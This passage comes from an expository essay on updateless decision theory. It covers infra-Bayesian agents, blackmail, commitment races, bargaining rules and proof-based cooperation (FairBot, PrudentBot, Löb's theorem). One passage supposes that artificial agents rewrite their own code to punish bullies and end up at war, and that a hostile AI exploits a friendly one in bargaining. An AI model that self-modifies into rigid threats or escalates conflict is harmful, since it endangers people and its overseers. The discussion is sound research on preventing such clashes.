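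One way to test whether a problem is fair for UDT is to replace the agent's code with different code that returns the same action for every observation. If the payoff changes, the problem is unfair. Newcomb's problem passes this test, and so does the problem with No-mega, who rewards anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. A fair problem can therefore still penalise what UDT recommends in another problem. Playing against CliqueBot fails the test, because CliqueBot defects if the agent's code has so much as an extra comment. But a person choosing which program to submit against CliqueBot faces a fair problem, since the payoff depends on which program they choose.

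Arbital defines the class of fair problems differently for different decision theories. In a problem that is fair for UDT, the payoff may depend on what the agent would do given any observation. In a problem that is fair for TDT, which updates on its observations before choosing, the payoff may depend only on what the agent does given the observations it actually received. Counterfactual mugging is therefore fair for UDT but unfair for TDT, because the payment after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

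A causal theorist could define a narrower class of fair problems that excludes any problem whose payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair, which is close to the usual causal reply that it rewards irrationality. Each side could claim that its theory is best in every fair problem, and they would disagree only about which problems are fair.

UDT does best on a wider class of problems than TDT does, which is a greater achievement. But this does not show that an agent should choose its act by asking which policy would have been best. The definition of the class already allows payoffs to depend on policies the agent will never have occasion to carry out, and the two sides disagree about whether an agent should care about these. Restricting the comparison to this class is a reasonable way to set aside problems that a theory's followers cannot win, but it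 begs the question if defenders use it to argue that UDT is the correct theory.

The restriction also does not protect an agent that meets an unfair opponent. A contributor to *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* accepts that the real world can be unfair, and describes fair problems roughly as a broad class that one algorithm could handle optimally. An agent that expects to meet many people who punish agents for using UDT would have good reason to follow a different decision theory.

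### Preparing for the worst case

The calculations about blackmail assume that the agent can assign a probability to each kind of attacker, which may be unrealistic. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the strongest guarantees for Bayesian agents hold only if the agent's hypotheses include the true environment or a sufficiently exact model of it. An agent cannot expect to meet this condition when its environment contains other agents as complex as itself.

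Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to solve this problem. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, set it out in 2020 in a series of posts that began with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They said that it "naturally leads to an implementation of UDT". An infra-Bayesian agent can have a set K of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy π for which

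min EU(π, ν), over all environments ν in K,

is largest. UDT would instead average EU(π, ν) using the prior probability of each environment. An infra-Bayesian agent can also use ordinary probabilities where it has them, and it keeps the worst-case rule for uncertainty it cannot quantify, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) compares the Bayesian approach with the worst-case rule using two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the proportion in the second is unknown. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of 1/2 in both urns, so a bet that pays 100 is worth 50 with either urn. Under the worst-case rule, the bet is still worth 50 with the first urn, but 0 with the second if that urn might contain no balls of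 the colour bet on.

The worst-case rule needs an extra device, which infra-Bayesians call the Nirvana trick, to deal with predictors. Suppose K contains one environment in which a perfect predictor has filled the opaque box and one in which it has left the box empty. If the agent's act contradicts the prediction, the theory assigns that outcome infinite utility. Such an outcome can't be the worst case, so the rule ignores it. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.

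When an observation rules out part of an environment, the agent also keeps the expected value of that part as a fixed amount, called an offset. In counterfactual mugging, K contains an environment in which Omega expects payment and one in which it expects refusal. After tails, the first has an offset of 5,000, which is half of the $10,000 that Omega would have paid after heads, and the second has an offset of 0. If the agent pays, only the first environment remains, and it is worth 5,000 − 50 = 4,950, whereas if the agent refuses, only the second remains, and it is worth 0. The agent therefore pays, as under UDT. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy said that the theory behaves more or less like functional decision theory on problems like Newcomb's.

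Aryal and colleagues built a small agent of this kind and tested it on simple games. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, but an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism may change these probabilities at every step. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It never switches, even if the first arm keeps paying more, because an adversary could be luring it. The Bayesian agents that did worse had priors concentrated on one corner of the possible range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

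The agent also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem. With $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one, it took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no Knightian uncertainty and the worst-case rule made no difference. The test shows the benefit of evaluating policies, which UDT also does.

A third experiment shows the advantages and disadvantages of the worst-case rule more clearly. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has some chance of giving a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent does not. Regret here is how far an agent's reward falls short of what an agent with full knowledge of the world could expect.

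| True frequency of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior. It avoided the disaster that followed from a very bad prior, but had about a hundred times the regret when the world was usually safe. The problems are small, with few possible outcomes, and the paper presents the agent only as a proof of concept.

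A set of environments does not have to describe an opponent in detail. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers beliefs that guarantee only a minimum value for a recommended action, counting both its immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. An agent could hold such a belief without being able to predict its opponent's next move.

In matching pennies, an agent that has no idea what its opponent will show can use the worst-case rule, which tells it to show heads or tails at random with equal probability. An agent that instead believes its opponent is equally likely to show heads or tails, whatever its own policy, expects the same payoff from always showing heads as from randomising, so it has no reason to randomise. If it always shows heads, it could lose every round to an opponent that knows its policy, while an agent that randomises evenly would break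 even on average.

Preparing for the worst case can make an agent easier to blackmail. Suppose the agent knows only that between 0 and 15% of attackers punish regardless. If it considers every value in that range equally likely, it expects to lose 7.5 by refusing and 10 by paying, so it refuses. Under the worst-case rule, refusing counts as a loss of 15, so the agent pays, and attackers who can predict this will threaten it every time.

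## Opponents that commit to a demand first

The calculations about blackmail used a fixed share of attackers who punish regardless. But an attacker that wants to maximise its payoff may choose to become one of them by making itself indifferent to that payoff, because a target that is certain it will be punished for refusing has good reason to pay. Thomas Schelling analysed tactics of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and Derek Parfit took the idea to an extreme in 1984.

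Parfit imagined people who can see each other's dispositions and who never do what they believe will be worse for them. One of them becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him, and refuses to cooperate unless he gets the largest share of the benefits. The others agree, because refusing would be worse for them. Parfit's remedy was to become an equally visible "threat-ignorer", since nobody gains by threatening such a person.

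In Parfit's example, a man with a bomb enslaves his only companion on a desert island, and the companion frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. The man later forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The companion ignores him and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the companion to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it at that moment. Some causal decision theorists take a similar view of one-boxing. Under UDT, acting on the disposition is rational too, provided that ignoring the threat was the best policy by the companion's prior.

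### A rock marked 9

Suppose two players divide $10 by each naming a demand. If the demands total $10 or less, both players get what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. The best reply to a demand is to ask for the remainder, so every pair of demands that totals exactly $10 is a Nash equilibrium, whether the split is even or $9 to $1.

Suppose the agent's opponent is a rock with a 9 painted on it, which counts as a demand for $9. The agent can read the number before it makes its own demand. It should ask for $1, because asking for more would get it nothing. UDT gives the same answer as long as the number on the rock does not depend on the agent's policy.

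The answer changes if the opponent is a player that foresaw the agent's reply and turned itself into a rock for that reason. If the agent's policy is to take whatever is left, the player does well to commit to 9, because the agent will accept 1. If the agent's policy is to ask for 5 whatever it sees, a rock marked 9 would get nothing, so the player asks for 5 as well. The agent therefore gets 1 from a policy of yielding and 5 from a policy of holding out.

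By the time the agent sees them, neither rock will respond to anything it does. An agent that updates on what it sees will ask for 1 in both cases. UDT treats the two rocks differently if the agent knows their histories, because the agent's policy had no influence on the ordinary rock but determined whether the other one would exist.

Agents often do not know those histories. In an online discussion of whether agents should ever yield to threats, one critic gave the example of a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car. The critic argued that the driver should obviously swerve, as they should for a charging animal, but that this gives other players a reason to pose as boulders or animals. Someone who defended refusing replied that an agent should swerve for a boulder that only physics set in motion, but not for one that somebody pushed because they expected drivers to swerve. UDT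 makes much the same distinction, but this does not help a driver who can see the boulder but not what set it in motion.

Players can also commit to a demand through somebody else. A company may employ customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate, so arguing with them is like arguing with a rock. In this case the history is easy to work out. The customer's real opponent is the company, which probably considered how customers would react when it instructed the staff.

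The agent can deter disguises without being especially good at spotting them. Suppose it yields to rocks that look natural and refuses all others. A player that becomes a disguised rock gets 9 if the disguise works and nothing if it fails, so a disguise that works with probability v is worth 9v on average. Asking openly for half is worth 5. Players that know this will use disguises only if v is greater than 5/9, or about 56%.

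A harder case is a player that committed to demanding 9 because most people yield, without predicting what this agent would do. The defender of refusing thought the agent should refuse this player too. UDT supports that advice only if the agent's policy affects how many such players there are, perhaps because many of their other potential victims reason as the agent does. If the agent's reply could not have changed the player's decision, the 9 is as fixed for that agent as the number on an ordinary rock.

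### Accepting unfair splits some of the time

Yudkowsky proposed a policy between always yielding and always refusing. The agent first decides what a fair split is. If the other player demands more than its fair share, the agent accepts with a probability just low enough that the other player expects less than that share. When 5 is fair, the agent accepts a demand for 6 with probability just under 5/6, and a demand for 9 with probability just under 5/9. In both cases the other player expects slightly less than 5, so it would do better to ask for 5.

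The agent also gets more than it would by refusing outright. On average, it gets about 3.33 when the other player demands 6 and about 0.56 when they demand 9. Someone who had not seen this solution suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. That rule also makes an even split the best offer, but an agent following it would reject even splits half the time.

Ordinary rocks do not respond to the incentive. Let r be the share of the agent's opponents that are ordinary rocks marked 9, and suppose the rest foresee the agent's policy and make whatever demand suits them best. The agent cannot tell the two kinds apart.

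| Reply to a demand for 9 | Agent's payoff from an ordinary rock | Agent's payoff from a player that foresees the policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 5 | 5 − 5r |
| Accept with probability just under 5/9 | about 0.56 | 5 | about 5 − 4.44r |

As with blackmail, the best policy depends on how many opponents would make the demand anyway. Always refusing is better than always accepting if fewer than 80% of opponents are ordinary rocks, and Yudkowsky's rule is better than always accepting if fewer than 90% are. Against an ordinary rock, the rule loses about 44 cents on average, which is the cost of deterring everyone else.

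The price is higher in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose that a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve they get 0 each, and if they crash they get −100 each. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each of them 2 on average, which we can take as the fair payoff. If one driver throws away the steering wheel and the other swerves with probability p, the first driver expects

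5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100,

which is less than 2 if p is below about 97%. The second driver should therefore refuse to swerve about 3% of the time. That is enough to make throwing away the wheel a bad idea, but if the first driver has done it anyway, the second driver now expects about −3.8 instead of the −1 from swerving every time.

The rule also assumes that the agent knows what is fair. If the other player sincerely believes that it deserves $6, perhaps because it did more of the work, it will ask for $6 and the agent will refuse one time in six. Together they then get about $8.33 on average out of the $10 available. Small disagreements lose the players fairly little money in this game, and Yudkowsky's rule does much better here than rejecting every offer that falls short of one's own standard.

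Players are likely to disagree when their situations differ, because each can then appeal to a different reasonable principle. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split that maximises the product of the two players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could have got. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing the $10 and Bob has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $6.67 and Bob $3.33. If each insists on the solution that favours them, their demands add up to $11.67 and neither gets anything.

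A critic of Yudkowsky's proposal pointed out that the other player can use the same tactic. A player that thinks its fair share is 7 could accept the agent's demand for 5 with probability just under 3/5. The agent would then expect slightly less than 3, and would do better to ask for 3. Each player is trying to make the other adapt, and it is not clear why either should.

Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent players would refuse the terms of any opponent that tried to gain by being one step more sophisticated than they are. The critic replied that the refusing player loses money too, and that nothing guarantees that most intelligent players will share this attitude. Dai said that he did not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he could not resolve, and said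 that he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

### The race to commit

If the first player to commit gets the larger share, every player has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues from five premises that this could lead to disaster.

1. Some agents choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and do not care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists.
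2. These agents give in to credible threats and fixed demands, unless they are worried enough about their reputation.
3. They also make threats and demands whenever they expect others to give in without retaliating.
4. Among such agents, whoever commits first has a large advantage, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.
5. Agents that commit early know less, and may make commitments that clash with other agents' commitments.

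On these premises, both drivers in Chicken may throw away their steering wheels at the same moment. In Kokotajlo's more elaborate example, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up at war, although each only wanted to protect itself.

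An agent commits "first" if the other agent's choice depends on its commitment, regardless of which comes earlier in time. An agent that can predict an opponent's commitment faces that commitment as though the opponent had already made it, even if the opponent will not exist until next year. Merely thinking about an opponent can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, because it might discover a commitment and feel obliged to adapt to it.

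Kokotajlo thinks that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so the race would include a rush to become updateless. An updateless agent can also be both a bully and a coward in his sense. Its best policy is to make demands of players it expects, under its prior, to find out its policy and give in, but to give in itself to players it expects, under the same prior, to have already committed themselves.

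*The Commitment Races problem* does not claim that this is the most likely outcome. It compares the situation to the centipede game, in which players would do better together by waiting but each has a reason to stop early. Kokotajlo worries mainly about artificial agents, because they might be able to bind themselves by altering their own code. People find it much harder to bind themselves. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it.

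Kokotajlo doubts that reputation always solves the problem when players meet repeatedly. Yielding once invites further demands, which gives the agent a reason to refuse. But if both players begin by assuming that one of them will forever punish any departure from its preferred arrangement, that player can get its way in every round. The fear of future demands therefore helps the agent only if its opponents expect it to hold out.

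One respondent objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. In Chicken, a driver who puts on a blindfold cannot see the other driver throw away the steering wheel, so the other driver gains nothing by doing it. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on whatever one already believes. Two blindfolded drivers will crash if each is confident that the other will swerve.

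Another suggestion was to make commitments conditional, with exceptions for circumstances the agent has not yet thought of. An agent might commit to holding out for 5 unless it learns of a good reason not to. But it still has to decide what counts as a good reason. While deciding, it might realise that some opponent will demand 9 whatever happens, and yield in the ordinary way by making an exception for that opponent.

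Another proposal would impose a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ended, each player would confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of what the others had decided. This could prevent some accidental clashes, but only among players that adopt the procedure, and its proposer acknowledged that it would create new races.

Yudkowsky rejects the premise that capable agents would give in. In his view, commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. Kokotajlo accepted that better reasoners would probably avoid such races, but he was not confident that the first powerful artificial agents would reason that well. Under the textbook theories of rationality that their designers might use, an agent should give its best response to whatever the opponent has done.

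### Acting later as if one had committed

UDT seems to offer a way out of the race to commit first. An updateless agent does not need to make commitments early, when it knows little, because it can wait until it meets a problem and then do what it would have wanted to commit to. A respondent to Kokotajlo described this as the power to travel back in logical time.

Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to decide how much its imagined earlier self knows. If the earlier self knows that the opponent has committed to demanding 9, it will plan to accept 1, so being updateless gains the agent nothing. If the earlier self knows very little about bargaining, it may adopt a plan that the present agent can see is stupid. He knew of several attempts to specify the right amount of knowledge but thought they all failed, some by including too much and others too little.

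DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts part of the case for waiting. An updateless agent could avoid commitments that are bad only because it had not yet thought of another fair way to split the money. This requires the agent to put aside what it has learned when the moment comes and to convince others that it will, and DiGiovanni considers both to be big assumptions. Updating works well in almost every other kind of decision, so the agent would have to resist a strong habit, and other players might doubt that it could.

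Even with these assumptions, two updateless agents can make incompatible demands. Each has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other's, because an agent that adapts invites the other to ask for more. If neither adapts, they are in effect choosing simultaneously. Each then asks for as much as it expects to get, given its prior, and the demands may be incompatible because the priors may differ.

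Suppose each agent thinks the other will ask for 1 with probability q and for 5 otherwise. Asking for 9 is worth 9q and asking for 5 is worth 5, so an agent should ask for 9 if q is greater than 5/9. If both put q at 60%, each expects 5.4 from asking for 9. Both therefore ask for 9 and get nothing, even though each has followed the policy that is best by its prior.

Exact copies would avoid this. If both are certain to make the same demand, each gets nothing by demanding more than 5 and gets 5 by demanding 5. But two agents that both follow UDT are not necessarily copies. DiGiovanni points out that they could still differ in how they model the problem, which evidence they notice, and how they approximate calculations that are too long to carry out.

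He also stresses that bargaining differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one outcome is obviously better for both players than mutual defection, and a conditional program such as CliqueBot can secure it. In bargaining, each player prefers a different efficient outcome, and the ability to make conditional commitments does not determine which one they should choose.

A policy of insisting on fair demands works if almost everyone else adopts it, or if other players will adapt to it. DiGiovanni doubts that an agent can rely on either. The agent refuses to adapt for fear of exploitation, so it should not be very confident that others will adapt to it. He does not think extreme demands will be common, since a wider range of players will accept fair ones. He expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but claims that UDT does not guarantee that they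 will.

A commenter called interstice replied that an agent might have other reasons to moderate its demands. It might read its opponent's source code and see that the opponent will reject anything too high, or learn from experience that most players accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni agreed that both were possible, but noted that the source-code argument applies equally to a player committed to a high demand. Its opponents could read its code, see that it will not compromise, and lower their own demands.

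### Whether to let an action depend on what one learns

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that the difficulty comes from a general conflict between learning and bargaining power. In Chicken, an agent could decide to swerve if and only if the other driver goes straight. It would then never crash, but any opponent that knew its policy would go straight. An agent that always goes straight may win, but it crashes if the other driver does the same. Either policy is therefore a gamble, and agents with different priors will choose differently.

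Soto thinks that having an agent learn everything and then decide which information to use only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on all the information, an opponent can exploit that dependence. If it does not, the agent is being updateless about whatever it has left out, and it may be ignoring something important.

Yudkowsky objected that UDT does not tell agents to fear information, because an updateless agent responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated when he described such agents as scared of learning. But the agent still has to judge in advance which responses would make it exploitable, and its prior may be badly wrong about opponents it has never considered.

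One respondent suggested a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose money if Omega bet on a digit of π, but the respondent considered this acceptable. However, the agent would be vulnerable to an opponent whose commitment it could calculate. If it worked out that the opponent would ask for 9, it would treat that demand as fixed and ask for 1. The same weakness appears in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, where an agent does worse because it can work out what its predictor has guessed.

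Others in the discussion thought that more intelligent agents would find a way to coordinate. Soto replied that as a program for the board game Go improves, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself, because they improve at the same rate. He suspects that bargaining is more like playing against a copy, since cleverer players also find cleverer ways to get a larger share. The comparison is only partly convincing, because one Go player's win is the other's loss, whereas both drivers in Chicken want to avoid a crash and both benefit from getting better at avoiding one. Soto acknowledged that cooperation might improve faster than exploitation, but thought this needed an argument.

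Another respondent concluded that people want something from decision theory that it cannot provide outside fairly simple single-player problems. Soto largely agreed that the obstacle is a problem in game theory rather than a flaw in how people have formulated UDT. He still thought practical measures could make clashes much rarer, because real agents have particular beliefs and do not need a method that works for every possible prior.

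### Revising the prior

If an updateless agent's main weakness is that it fixed its prior too early, one remedy is to let it change the prior in limited ways. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) proposes this for agents that have failed to think of some possibilities, which is different from giving them a low probability. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include that possibility and then reconsiders its commitments from the revised prior.

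Suppose an agent knows of only two kinds of opponent, those who always ask for 1 and those who always ask for 9. It assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and it cannot tell them apart before naming its demand. Asking for 9 has an expected payoff of 6.3, compared with 3.5 for asking for 5 and 1 for asking for 1, so the agent plans to ask for 9. It then realises that some players might always ask for 5. If it assigns these players a probability of 50% in its revised prior and halves the other two probabilities, the expected payoff is 3.15 for asking for 9 and 4.25 for asking for 5. The agent therefore changes its plan to asking for 5 before it has met any opponent.

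The agent is still updateless about ordinary evidence. If it later learns which kind of opponent it faces, it uses the revised prior to decide how its demand should depend on that information. It would still pay Omega after losing the coin toss, because it already knew the coin could land either way.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a case that makes strict updatelessness look less attractive. A week after the agent has paid Omega, Omega returns and asks for the money again, saying it is using the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so paying looks as good as it did the first time. If Omega came back every week, the agent could go on paying over a result it had known for months. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn" and describes the open-minded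 version as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating by allowing some changes in probabilities.

Open-mindedness helps when an agent made a commitment because it had overlooked something. It less clearly helps two agents who have both considered everything relevant but started from different priors. It may also give opponents a new way to exploit the agent. A player committed to demanding 9 could point out other players like itself, hoping that the agent will treat them as fixed in its prior and yield. The agent would have to judge whether such players would exist if it refused them, which is the same problem it faced with the rocks.

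Soto sees open-minded updatelessness as a way of exploring which partial commitments are fairly safe, and does not think it removes the conflict between learning and bargaining power. One respondent defended open-minded updatelessness as a standard for rational choice. An agent that knows of specific ways being open-minded could harm it can include them in its prior and act accordingly. The respondent thought that, without such knowledge, it would be arbitrary to assume that the harm outweighs the benefit.

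The clash between two agents that each put q at 60% also depends on their having exact probabilities for opponents they know little about. In a later review of his own essay, DiGiovanni wrote that he now considered accepting precise probabilities uncritically a deeper mistake than most of those he had criticised. He also called equilibrium a misleading way to think about games. But replacing the probabilities with a worst-case rule does not help much when dividing $10. If the opponent might ask for all of it, every demand has a worst-case payoff of $0. If the agent knows that the opponent will ask for at most $9, it will ask for $1 under the worst-case rule, and an opponent that foresees this will take the rest.

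### Making clashes less costly

Some researchers have turned from preventing incompatible demands to reducing the damage from them. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how players interact that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have played. For example, two players dividing $10 could agree that each will get $1 if their demands clash. As long as they make the same demands as before, both gain when those demands clash and neither is ever worse off.

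Yudkowsky had suggested a more gradual version, in which each player starts from the outcome it considers fair and then offers a series of concessions. Each concession lowers the other player's payoff slightly and the conceding player's own payoff by more. A player might begin with 100 for each side, then offer to take 98 and leave the other 99, then 96 and 98. Two players with somewhat different ideas of fairness will usually agree on an outcome that wastes a little but is much better than a fight. Neither can gain by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness if the other's offers stay the same.

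The other player may ask for more under the agreement, because a clash would leave it with more than nothing. Suppose again that an opponent asks for 1 with probability q and for 5 otherwise. When a clash leaves both players with nothing, asking for 9 is better than asking for 5 only if q is greater than 5/9. If the agreement gives each player 1 after a clash, asking for 9 is worth 9q + (1 − q) = 8q + 1, which is greater than 5 if q is greater than 1/2. An agent that puts q at 52% would therefore ask for 5 without the agreement and 9 with it.

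DiGiovanni therefore thinks a player might refuse to take part. In his example, a hostile AI believes that a friendly one will back down if the alternative is a costly conflict. The hostile AI rejects the procedure because the friendly AI would bargain harder if conflict were less costly. The friendly AI could promise not to demand more than it would have otherwise, but it would have to convince the hostile AI of what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

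People still disagree about how serious the problem is. A LessWrong post from April 2025 was titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, has continued to work on the problem and published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

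## Cooperation by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike in bargaining, a program can aim for mutual cooperation without settling who gets the larger share. CliqueBot does this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, so it needs no prior over opponents. But if many people each wrote their own version, every version would defect against all the others, which Barasz and colleagues liken to all-out war between cliques.

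A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would then have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the move it returns. But if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by having programs prove facts about each other instead of running each other.

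### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express a claim about what a program returns as a claim about arithmetic.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since it can easily prove that a program that always cooperates will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot, because PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates if PA proves only true statements. On the same assumption, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

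Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument at the first attempt. Most expected both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

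### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for the claim that PA contains a proof of P. Because proofs have numerical codes, □P is itself a statement of arithmetic, and PA can reason about it. Löb's theorem is that

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

In words, if PA can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then PA can prove the statement itself. PA therefore does not prove □P → P for every P, even though this only amounts to trusting PA's proofs. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the false hypothesis.

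The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any sentence P, logicians can construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", or □L → P. Suppose PA proves □P → P.

1. If L is provable, then □L → P is provable too, because PA proves the two equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then □L is also provable, because PA can check any particular proof.
3. It follows from these two steps that if L is provable, so is P. Since PA proves □P → P, and can carry out all of this reasoning itself, it proves □L → P.
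4. This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
5. PA therefore also proves □L, and from □L and □L → P it proves P.

Now suppose two people each write a FairBot, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second will, so PA proves □B → A. For the same reason, PA proves □A → B.
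2. If A and B are both provable, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other player's FairBot would then defect too, so the two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

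The argument depends on how each program responds to proofs, not on how its author wrote it. The two programs can even use different axioms, as long as the axioms they share are strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent.

The proof also does not depend on cooperation being good for the players. FairBots cooperate with each other because cooperation is the move for which they require a proof. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection throughout the argument shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, although each would get more if both cooperated.

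### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, and they blame anthropomorphism for the view that it is right to cooperate with a program that trusts everyone. They imagine a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly will not. With suitable payoffs, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, and few people would think she should infect her friends in return. Barasz and colleagues add that she might well negotiate with the virus if it could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly.

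PrudentBot corrects the fault by adding a second test. It cooperates only if

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot,

where PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second, because it cooperates with DefectBot too. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and gets 3.

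The second test needs the stronger system because it requires a proof that another program's search fails. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it cannot find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find such a proof and cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that this is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against copies of itself.

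When the second test uses PA+1, FairBot passes it, and PA can verify this. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot applies the same condition to PrudentBot, so the proof that two FairBots cooperate also works for FairBot and PrudentBot, and for two PrudentBots.

The table gives each program's move and payoff against the others, with the row program first. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

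| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (0, 3) | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (0, 3) |
| **DefectBot** | D, C (3, 0) | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) |
| **FairBot** | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C (3, 0) | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |

When each of the four programs plays all four once, including a copy of itself, CooperateBot averages a payoff of 1, DefectBot 1.5, FairBot 1.75 and PrudentBot 2. PrudentBot scores higher than FairBot only because it exploits CooperateBot.

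### Moves without payoffs

The payoffs in the table result from the moves and do not affect them. FairBot and PrudentBot search for proofs about the opponent's moves, and their code does not refer to the payoffs. If we raised DefectBot's payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 300, DefectBot would still defect and both programs would still defect against it.

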